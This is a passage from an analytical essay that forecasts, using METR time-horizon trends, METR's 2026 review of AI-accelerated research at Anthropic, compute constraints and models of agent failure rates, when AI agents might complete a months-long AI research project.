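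Malo and colleagues did the most explicit calculation, in October 2026. They fitted a trend line like METR's twice, to the record horizons since 2019 and to those since 2023, excluding models with horizons above 16 hours. To see how much the result depends on individual models, they resampled their list of models at random 10,000 times and recorded when each new line crossed the target. For a one-work-month horizon at 50% success, the middle 90% of the dates ran from April 2027 to February 2028. That interval reflects only uncertainty from the choice of models, and leaves out any error in METR's tasks.

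The last column below extends each line to 1,500 hours. These extensions are arithmetic and do not come from the sources.

| Extrapolation | One work-month | The example project |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 50% success | 2028 to 2031 | early 2030s |
| *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, 7-month doubling, 50% | end of 2029 | late 2031 |
| *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, 4-month doubling, 50% | end of 2027 | early 2029 |
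| Malo and colleagues, trend since 2019, 50% | November 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Malo and colleagues, trend since 2023, 50% | September 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| Malo and colleagues, trend since 2019, 80% | August 2030 | spring 2032 |
| Malo and colleagues, trend since 2023, 80% | September 2028 | late 2029 |

Even the fastest of these lines reaches the example project later than March 2028, partly because its doubling time is 129 days (about 4.2 months) rather than 3.6 months, and partly because it starts from a lower point. Malo and colleagues start from their fitted line, which passes through the middle of the models, whereas the table at the beginning of this section starts from the best model measured. Their line since 2023 implies a horizon of about 11 hours in April 2026, when Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Starting from the best model is a little optimistic, because a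 model can hold the record partly through a lucky measurement, but starting from the fitted line is pessimistic if the pace has recently picked up.

So far, progress has been faster than the trends predicted. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the leading models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. By their newer fit, horizons would reach a work-week in about December 2026, and by their longer fit, in November 2027. If Astra did reach a work-week when it came out in September, it was three months ahead of the first date and 14 months ahead of the second, although METR had changed its tasks since those fits were made.

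This record is a reason to distrust the seven-month doubling time, which has been too slow for every leading model of the past two years. It is a weaker reason to expect the 129-day line to be too slow as well, because that line already includes most of the speed-up that the older one missed. Malo and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, according to a paraphrase by Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. The paper's more than 20 authors include Alan Chan, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's summary refers more broadly to "benchmark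 trends and other evidence" that lead some experts to think AI research could be fully automated within a few years.

The paper is mainly about the "intelligence explosion" that might follow, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months. Its authors consider such an explosion far from certain, according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

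On the faster trend, the 1,500-hour example project reaches 50% success around mid-2028. A two-month project for one person, or 333 hours, reaches 80% at about the same time. That is 6.7 doublings from 3.1 hours, which at 3.6 to four months each gives a date between April and July 2028. The full 1,500 hours would reach 80% around the end of 2028 or early 2029. The agreement between the paper and this arithmetic is weak confirmation, because extrapolations from benchmark trends probably rely on METR's series too, and both may rest on the same data.

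### Must the horizon grow faster than exponentially?

All these dates assume exponential growth, in which each doubling takes as long as the last. There is an argument that the doublings have to get shorter. A very capable agent would succeed more than half the time on tasks of any length, so it would have no finite 50% horizon. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such an agent ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

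A simple model shows how an agent that recovers from its mistakes could have no horizon. Suppose that the agent goes off track once in every 50 hours of work on average, and that a project succeeds if the agent is on track when it ends. If the agent never notices its mistakes, its 50% horizon is 35 hours. If it needs 100 hours on average to get back on track, its horizon is 46 hours, and if it needs 55 hours, its horizon is 81 hours. If it needs less than 50 hours on average, it recovers faster than it goes wrong, so its chance of success stays above 50% however long the project lasts, and its 50% horizon is infinite.

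If the agent goes off track at rate m and recovers at rate r, its chance of being on track at the end of a very long project is r / (m + r). This exceeds one half when r is greater than m. For an unlimited 80% horizon, r must be at least four times m, so the agent in the example would have to recover within 12.5 hours.

The model also implies that the trend could give little warning before the limit on the horizon disappears. Cutting the recovery time from 100 hours to 55 adds only 35 hours to the horizon, but the next small improvement removes the limit altogether.

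Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* allows for growth of this kind. AI could also produce such growth by speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's investigation at Anthropic, reports that capabilities there have recently advanced about twice as fast as before. But the argument from recovery would apply even if human researchers did all the work of improving AI.

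The weak point in the argument that an agent's horizon could become unlimited is the assumption that the agent can recover from every kind of mistake. An agent can tell that something is wrong when a test fails or a program crashes, but it may never notice a flawed comparison that yields a plausible number. Suppose that an agent makes an average of one mistake it never notices every 2,000 hours, and recovers from all others immediately. Its 50% horizon is then at most 1,390 hours, slightly less than the example project. The horizon becomes unlimited only if the rate of unnoticed mistakes falls to zero. If developers only keep halving that rate at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth.

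An agent could match human performance with a finite horizon. About half of the human attempts at METR's longer collections of tasks failed, so an agent that did exactly as well would also fail many tasks. The argument holds only if agents are considerably more dependable than the people METR timed, at least on the longest tasks.

METR looked for faster growth in its data by fitting straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves to the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the straight line or the hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a fixed date. This is evidence against a smooth hyperbola, but weaker evidence against a late and sudden bend like the one in the model above. The data also end just as the shorter doubling times were becoming visible.

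The horizon took about 6.3 months to double between GPT-4 and o1, 3.7 months between o1 and GPT-5, three months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and four months between Opus 4.6 and Astra. If growth were steadily accelerating, each doubling time should be shorter than the one before. The last one isn't, although the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that the difference between three months and four means little. A single change of pace around 2024, followed by a steady trend, fits these numbers at least as well as continuous acceleration.

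The more dramatic forecasts have already proved too early. According to Naam, the fast-takeoff scenario in *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted that by late 2026 agents would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. METR's latest reported figure is about a week.

A milder acceleration remains possible, but it would change the date for the example project less than the argument suggests. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. It would pass 1,500 hours in December 2027, only about three months earlier than with a constant doubling time. If each doubling were 20% shorter than the last, it would pass 1,500 hours in September 2027. For 80% success, a 10% reduction per doubling moves the date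 from December 2028 to April 2028. Acceleration makes a larger difference for projects that take decades of work, because the horizon must double many more times to reach them.

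## Will progress keep its pace until then?

The projected date of March 2028 assumes that time horizons will keep doubling every 3.6 months for another year and a half. Whether they do depends on how fast AI companies add computing power ("compute"), how quickly researchers find better algorithms, and how much of the research AI itself does. Almost everything outsiders knew about AI's share of the research came from the companies until autumn 2026, when METR studied it from inside one of them.

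### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

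The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the full list and METR's remark that Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic therefore made about as much progress as it used to make in two. Some of the evidence comes from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

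METR's overall judgement also draws on the other data and is less precise. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, METR reasons that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it, but that these don't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, and would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

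Most of this help comes from AI assisting human researchers. METR learned from Anthropic that AI could not yet independently contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. AI can therefore double the pace of research well before it can carry out the example project.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement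 more than is ideal.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published lower figures than METR's during the year. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than twofold. In September, its system card (the safety and testing report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

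The August wording mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, by which point it planned to have stronger security and monitoring. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, just below the threshold, but concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in the filing for its stock market launch, that it has crossed the threshold.

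In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. The later estimates are better supported, but several use the same index, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### How much earlier could the milestone come?

A faster rise in the index should shorten the horizon's doubling time by about the same factor, because each doubling corresponds to a roughly fixed number of index points. The table applies METR's range and Toby Ord's lower estimate of 1.4 to the trend that starts at 40 hours in September 2026. All the dates are calculated by extending that trend, and the 80% column again assumes that GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a little under eight hours.

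| Speed-up beyond the current trend | Doubling time | Example project, 50% success | Example project, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | March 2028 | December 2028 |
| 1.3 times | 2.8 months | November 2027 | June 2028 |
| 1.4 times | 2.6 months | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| 2 times | 1.8 months | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| 3 times | 1.2 months | March 2027 | June 2027 |

The lower rows apply only if the 3.6-month doubling time doesn't already include the speed-up. That figure probably includes at least part of the speed-up, because METR's November results cover models released well after October 2025.

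The horizons of public models also show no doubling in the pace of progress. Between o1 and GPT-5, the best horizon doubled every 3.7 months. If progress had become twice as fast in October 2025, the best horizon would have grown from GPT-5's three hours to more than 200 hours by September 2026, but Astra reached about 40 hours. One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, whose models set some of the earlier records. METR lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic as one reason its estimate could be too high. Another explanation is that Anthropic had not yet released its best models.

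Ord's estimate of 1.4 comes from a different reading of the same test scores. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. If the jump is treated separately, the remaining trend is less steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in the public report. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. (Rodriguez reports all three views.)

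Progress could plausibly be 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast as the current trend, which would bring the 50% date forward by four or five months. The June 2027 date requires the whole industry to speed up as much as METR thinks Anthropic did, on top of a trend that probably already includes some of that speed-up.

### Could the acceleration feed itself?

Better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. This loop can speed up progress without making it accelerate forever. In METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new economic model of the loop and ask whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

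The answer depends on whether AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more effort than the last. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes 30% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling also lets AI raise research output by 20%, the next one takes 1.3/1.2 times as long, or about 8% longer, and AI companies have to keep adding staff and compute to maintain their pace. If AI raises output by 50% instead, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating even without added resources.

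Starting from 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, the weaker loop without added resources would reach the example project in July 2028, and the stronger one in November 2027. The dispute therefore changes the estimated date of the milestone by about four months in either direction. It matters far more for what happens afterward, because the difference compounds with each doubling.

The usual argument against a strong loop is that compute is limited, so even researchers with excellent AI assistants have to wait for their experiments to run. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company as much. But if the polls were right and the overall pace of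 progress had doubled, the work that AI speeds up would have taken about 55% of the original time, and waiting and other fixed delays the rest. Even if AI made that work instantaneous, progress would be only 2.2 times as fast as it was without AI, unless AI also found ways to learn as much from fewer experiments.

Estimates of how much AI raises individual productivity had been disputed since spring. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. According to The Decoder, the median answer in a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that all of an employee's work, including meetings and thinking,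 went four times as fast. Anthropic also thought the true figure was somewhat lower than four.

Naam claims that agents improve much more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. His claim concerns an earlier link in the loop, between test scores and useful research. If he is right, each benchmark gain adds little to research output, and the loop is weak.

METR's November findings weaken the argument from compute more than Naam's argument. METR measured the progress of a whole company, so its estimate includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

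Naam's objection still largely holds, because the index consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers. METR acknowledges this weakness but also sees signs that the index has sometimes understated real progress. In mathematics, for example, test scores have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

The findings changed some specialists' minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and afterwards said he had been seriously wrong. But a single doubling of the pace doesn't show whether the loop sustains itself, because a weak loop could also double the pace without raising it further. Better evidence would be a speed-up that kept growing from one model to the next while staff and compute grew no faster than before.

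### What if compute grows more slowly?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the opposite risk in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of algorithms, and the research that improves algorithms also needs compute. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress both directly, through smaller training runs, and indirectly, through fewer experiments.

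In a simplified form, the growth rate of the horizon is

g_H = b × (g_C + g_A)

where g_C is the growth rate of compute, g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and b is how strongly the horizon responds to both. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a fixed multiple a of the rate at which compute grows, then g_A = a × g_C, and the formula becomes

g_H = b × (1 + a) × g_C

The horizon's exponential growth rate is then proportional to that of compute. If compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate halves, and the horizon takes twice as long to double.

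How much a slowdown affects the example project depends mostly on when it starts. The next table shows what happens if the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 to 7.2 months at different dates.

| Compute growth halves in | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | June 2029 | November 2030 |
| July 2027 | December 2028 | May 2030 |
| January 2028 | June 2028 | November 2029 |
| January 2029 or later | March 2028 | December 2028 |

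A slowdown in early 2027 would delay the milestone by more than a year. A slowdown that begins in January 2028 would delay the 50% date by only three months, because less than one doubling would remain by then. It would still delay the 80% date by 11 months.

The model probably overstates how quickly a slowdown would take effect. The formula implies that if a company's compute stopped growing, the horizon would stop growing too. But the company could still run new experiments on its existing machines every month, so algorithmic progress would more likely slow gradually than stop at once.

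METR's November findings also fit the model poorly. If capabilities at Anthropic now improve twice as fast even though training compute has not grown faster, capabilities no longer grow in proportion to compute. The model leaves out research done by AI, which METR considers the main cause of the speed-up. A strong feedback loop would partly make up for slower growth in compute, but only to the extent that AI can make research less dependent on experiments.

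### Chips, power and money

Compute can't quadruple every year for long. If it did, and each year's chips delivered 40% more computation for the same money and electricity, the budget and the power supply would still have to grow 2.9-fold a year, or about 23-fold in three years. A company that starts with one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would then need about 23 gigawatts. Building enough power plants, grid connections and chip factories takes years, so companies have to commit the money long before they know whether the models will earn it back.

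Anthropic's finances show the scale of these bets. Its amended filing of 2 November lists contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the $895.4 billion equals more than 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic could pay it off much sooner if revenue kept growing quickly, but could hardly sign further contracts of this size if revenue stalled.

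Revenue growth is limited too. Todd calculated in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Anthropic's growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which is still more than fourfold a year. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold annually from $67 billion a year in late 2026, it would exceed half of the world's current economic output by late 2029. At fourfold growth, it would get there about two years later. Growth in spending that depends on such revenue has to slow well before then.

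This arithmetic supports the argument that the present drivers of AI progress may fade between 2028 and 2032. Cheaper chips and better algorithms could still sustain some progress after that. But companies can multiply their spending for only a limited number of years, and a milestone that AI doesn't reach in that time could take much longer.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach 50% success on the example project before limits on compute are likely to matter, and 80% success when those limits may be starting to matter. With a doubling time of seven months, both dates fall within the period when the limits are likely to matter, so they should move even later. The limits therefore widen the gap between the fast and slow forecasts.

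Some of the recent pace may fade even earlier, because it came from a new training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trend curves on four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small part of their compute, so they could expand it much faster than their total budgets. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of training compute and grew tenfold a year while the total grew fourfold, its share would be about 16% after three years and 39% after four. Soon afterwards it could grow only as fast as the total.

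*METR Time Horizons* gives this as the reason to expect slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time returned to seven months at the end of 2027, AI systems would reach 50% success on the example project in June 2028, three months later than on the current trend.

### Slowing down by choice

On 12 September, while METR was still working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. AI companies also paused some of their training in 2026.

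A pause will delay the milestone by no more than its own length if research then resumes at the old pace, and the delay may be shorter if the company keeps developing algorithms in the meantime. If only the leading company pauses, the delay also can't exceed its lead over the next company. Pausing a model's release would delay outsiders' access to it, but not when an agent could first complete a project inside the company.

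A lasting agreement would matter more. If the leading companies halved their pace of progress from January 2027, the 50% date would move from March 2028 to June 2029, as in the first row of the compute table. The agreement would need all the companies near the front to take part, and a way to verify that they did.

There is little sign of a slowdown so far. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's stock market filing, the company will not slow down on its own, and its core business plan is to let AI take over more of its own development. On this reading, Anthropic also warns that it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't do this.

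## Does success on shorter tasks add up to a finished project?

All the dates so far assume that an agent with a 50% horizon of 1,500 hours would finish half of all projects the size of the example. METR has no tasks anywhere near that long, so the assumption depends on how an agent's chance of success falls as the work gets longer. Toby Ord proposes a simple rule for this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* An agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. More generally, if an agent fails at a constant rate per hour of human work, its chance of success is

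p(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where t is the length of the task in person-hours and H is the agent's 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, with H as their half-life. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

Under this rule, the chance of success falls quickly as projects get longer. An agent with a horizon of 500 hours would complete the 1,500-hour example project 12.5% of the time, because the project lasts three half-lives. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need a horizon of about 4,660 hours. GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of roughly 40 hours, would succeed about once in 190 billion attempts. METR's logistic curve, with the slope of 0.6 estimated earlier for Mythos Preview, gives an agent with the same 40-hour horizon a 4% chance.

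### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord's rule predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, the ratio was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. For Mythos Preview it is at most 0.19, because its 50% horizon is known only as a lower bound. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted logistic curves to ten leading models in METR's newer data, and the slopes imply ratios between 0.10 and 0.25. All ten are below the prediction, but the models attempted largely the same tasks, so a quirk of the tasks could affect them all.

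Part of the gap comes from the way METR fits its curves. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can only fit those failures by becoming flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR (2026) tested this effect by treating Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This brought the ratio of the two horizons to somewhat over 0.2, still short of 0.32.

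Errors in the task lengths flatten the curve too. If METR records a four-hour task as a one-hour task, agents will fail it more often than expected for a one-hour task. METR estimates that four in five individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that four in five of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four.

These errors make the size of the gap uncertain, but success probably falls more gradually than it would with a constant failure rate. If so, agents would do worse than Ord's rule predicts on tasks shorter than their horizon, and better on longer ones.

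Ord himself abandoned the constant rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

This is Ord's original rule when k equals 1. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls the longer an agent works without failing. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For the people METR had timed, it was 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents' failure rates probably fall during a task.

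An agent with a constant failure rate would succeed 6% of the time on a task four times as long as its 50% horizon. It would succeed 20% of the time if k were 0.6, which Ord takes as typical for agents, and 31% of the time if k were 0.37, the human value. People would therefore finish long projects more often than agents with the same 50% horizon. Newer models fail less often at every stage, but their k has hardly changed.

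### Falling failure rates or unequal tasks?

The gradual decline could also arise because some tasks suit the agent better than others. Suppose that its failure rate is constant within every task, but that half of all tasks have a half-life of four hours and the other half, which suit it better, have one of 100 hours. Across all tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is about 14 hours and its 80% horizon is 2.8 hours. The ratio is 0.2, close to that of Mythos Preview, even though the failure rate never falls within any task. The agent's average failure rate per hour looks lower on long tasks because most of its successes on them are on the kind that suits it.

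Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that the problem is general. Any logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length could come from a mix of easier and harder tasks in which the failure rate rises within each task. Better measurements of the curve therefore can't settle whether the failure rate rises within a task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help answer this question, and METR's public data contain tens of thousands of runs. If an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, two successes in two runs of a ten-hour task should be as likely as one success on a 20-hour task, because both require 20 hours of work without failing. This remains true if some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. The single task with the same chance of success as the two runs would be longer than 20 hours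 if the failure rate fell during a task, and shorter if it rose.

For GPT-5 in METR's older data, the matching task was only about 1.2 times as long, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 1.4. This estimate compares runs from different batches, so a fault affecting a whole batch can't make them agree. All five leading models in that data set had intervals entirely below two, which suggests a rising failure rate. In the newer data, nine of the ten leading models had intervals entirely below two when Zhao used all pairs of runs, as did three of the five for which pairs from different batches were available. But when Zhao included only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten did. No interval in Zhao's main analyses was entirely above two, so the data provide no evidence that failure rates fall.

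A ratio below two doesn't prove that agents' mistakes pile up as they work, either. Perhaps a task that takes people twice as long is simply more than twice as hard for an agent. To tell these apart, someone would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping at intermediate milestones. Zhao's method also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, which the data can't confirm. (The paper has a single author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code.)

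The cause of the gradual decline matters when deciding whether to give a project to one agent or to several in turn. It doesn't matter for predicting how often agents will complete a randomly chosen project, as long as the curve is right. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of completing the example project, and three fresh agents each do a third of it instead, with perfect handovers and no checking. If the failure rate is constant, their chance is still 50%. If it falls during a task (k of 0.6), their chance drops to 34%, because each new agent has to get through the risky early hours again. If it rises (k of 2, roughly what Zhao's estimates suggest), their chance improves to 79%.

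### Why reliability is harder to forecast

The next table compares the three curves for the example project. It starts from Astra's 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and assumes that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months while each curve keeps its shape. All values are calculated.

| | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a 40-hour horizon | almost zero | 0.2% | 4% |
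| Success with a 500-hour horizon | 12.5% | 26% | 28% |
| 50% horizon needed for 80% success | 4,660 hours | 9,900 hours | 7,400 hours |
| 50% horizon needed for 99% success | 103,000 hours | 1.7 million hours | 303,000 hours |
| Date of 50% success | March 2028 | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| Date of 80% success | September 2028 | January 2029 | December 2028 |
| Date of 99% success | January 2030 | April 2031 | July 2030 |

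The curves give the same date for 50% success because each passes through the 50% horizon by definition. Their dates differ by four months at 80% success and by 15 months at 99%. With a doubling time of seven months, the difference at 99% would be more than two years.

In practice, the choice of curve also affects the 50% horizon, but less than it affects horizons at higher success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that estimates from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and two at 80%. At 3.6 months per doubling, those differences equal about two months of progress at 50% and 3.6 months at 80%. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, a bigger gap than in the table.

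METR's data aren't enough to show which of the two curves fits better. The Weibull curve fit better for seven of the 14 models Hamilton compared, and the logistic for the other seven. The curves are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success, and distinguishing them at higher success rates requires observing many rare failures. According to METR (2026), measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. One human attempt at each of 300 tasks as long as the example project would take 450,000 person-hours, or 225 work-years.

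Even the 80% horizon depends on what counts as a typical task. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), estimates how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For one recent model, he calculates an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but only about five minutes on randomly chosen tasks, because the hardest ones lower the average. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Researchers from METR replied that their method already comes close to measuring randomly chosen tasks, and a similar analysis by one of them had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. On Moss's exponential trend, the 50% horizon reaches one work-month in September 2028 under either definition. The 80% horizon reaches it in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and in October 2030 for randomly chosen ones.

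A fixed success rate can also be a stricter standard than people meet. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that holding the rate constant at every task length probably understates progress towards human-level performance. In METR's data, people's success rate also fell with length, from about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half to a little over 20% on tasks of 12 hours. Nobody has measured how often three researchers succeed at a three-month project, so an agent held to 80% may have to succeed more often than the team it would replace.

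### Is a project more than its tasks?

Applying the curves to a project assumes that it is a longer version of the tasks METR uses. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* disputes this. A programmer who finishes one part of a large project also understands the problem slightly better, and twenty such small insights may lead the programmer to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and its memory is then erased, no agent accumulates these insights.

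Large projects also contain more detail than anyone can consider at once, so people have to know which details matter for each step. Goals change too. Scalyr, a company founded by the essay's author, lost its largest customer midway, and its staff spent months deciding on a new direction and several years carrying it out.

Most of these examples come from Scalyr's system, which took about 100 person-years, more than a hundred times the labour of the example project. The author also describes Writely, which later became Google Docs. Three people built its first version in about four months, slightly more work than the example project. The author says they could easily keep the whole system in their heads, fixed problems as they came up, and didn't worry about the long-term consequences of their decisions. On this evidence, the difficulties of large projects mostly begin well beyond 1,500 hours.

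But early mistakes are harder to fix later in a research project than in the first version of a product. Writely's founders could leave problems until after release. If the three researchers in the example choose a badly tuned baseline in the first week, every later comparison is wrong, and they may not find out until they write the paper. An early choice can therefore do serious damage even in a project small enough for one person to keep in mind.

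A reader of the essay who does research on language models replied that such projects usually take three to four months and rarely more than nine. The reader thought that even the longer ones split easily into parts, which makes AI research easier to automate than software engineering. This is one researcher's experience, but it is with the same kind of project as the example.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging. An eight-hour task divides somewhat better, though its parts keep affecting each other. A month of work often benefits from being divided, and people nearly always divide projects that take years. If most long software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress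 on a project of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all of them would keep records thorough enough that no agent needed to understand the whole project. Human teams rarely keep such records, but agents are cheap and patient enough to do it.

Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because understanding the whole project helps people in ways that a list of tasks can't capture. She guesses that it might take two months to divide a six-month project into tasks that people could do without that understanding. If planning took the same share of the example project, it would take 500 hours, which is still 12 times Astra's horizon. On the trend used above, agents would have a 50% chance of completing the planning in October 2027. The whole project would succeed less often, since other agents would also have to carry out the plan.

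Cotra reports on Planned Obsolescence that a colleague suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. The two measures are almost the same for METR's shorter tasks, but differ for work that a team can divide. If team time is the better measure, METR's horizons should have started to grow faster than exponentially around March 2026. The horizon's doubling time of roughly four months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Astra shows no sign of this so far.

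METR's tasks can't settle whether success on shorter tasks adds up to a finished project, because none of them involves working with other people. According to METR, it isn't clear whether a three-year horizon would mean an AI that replaces an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or an AI that needs no feedback.

### What checking and restarting can repair

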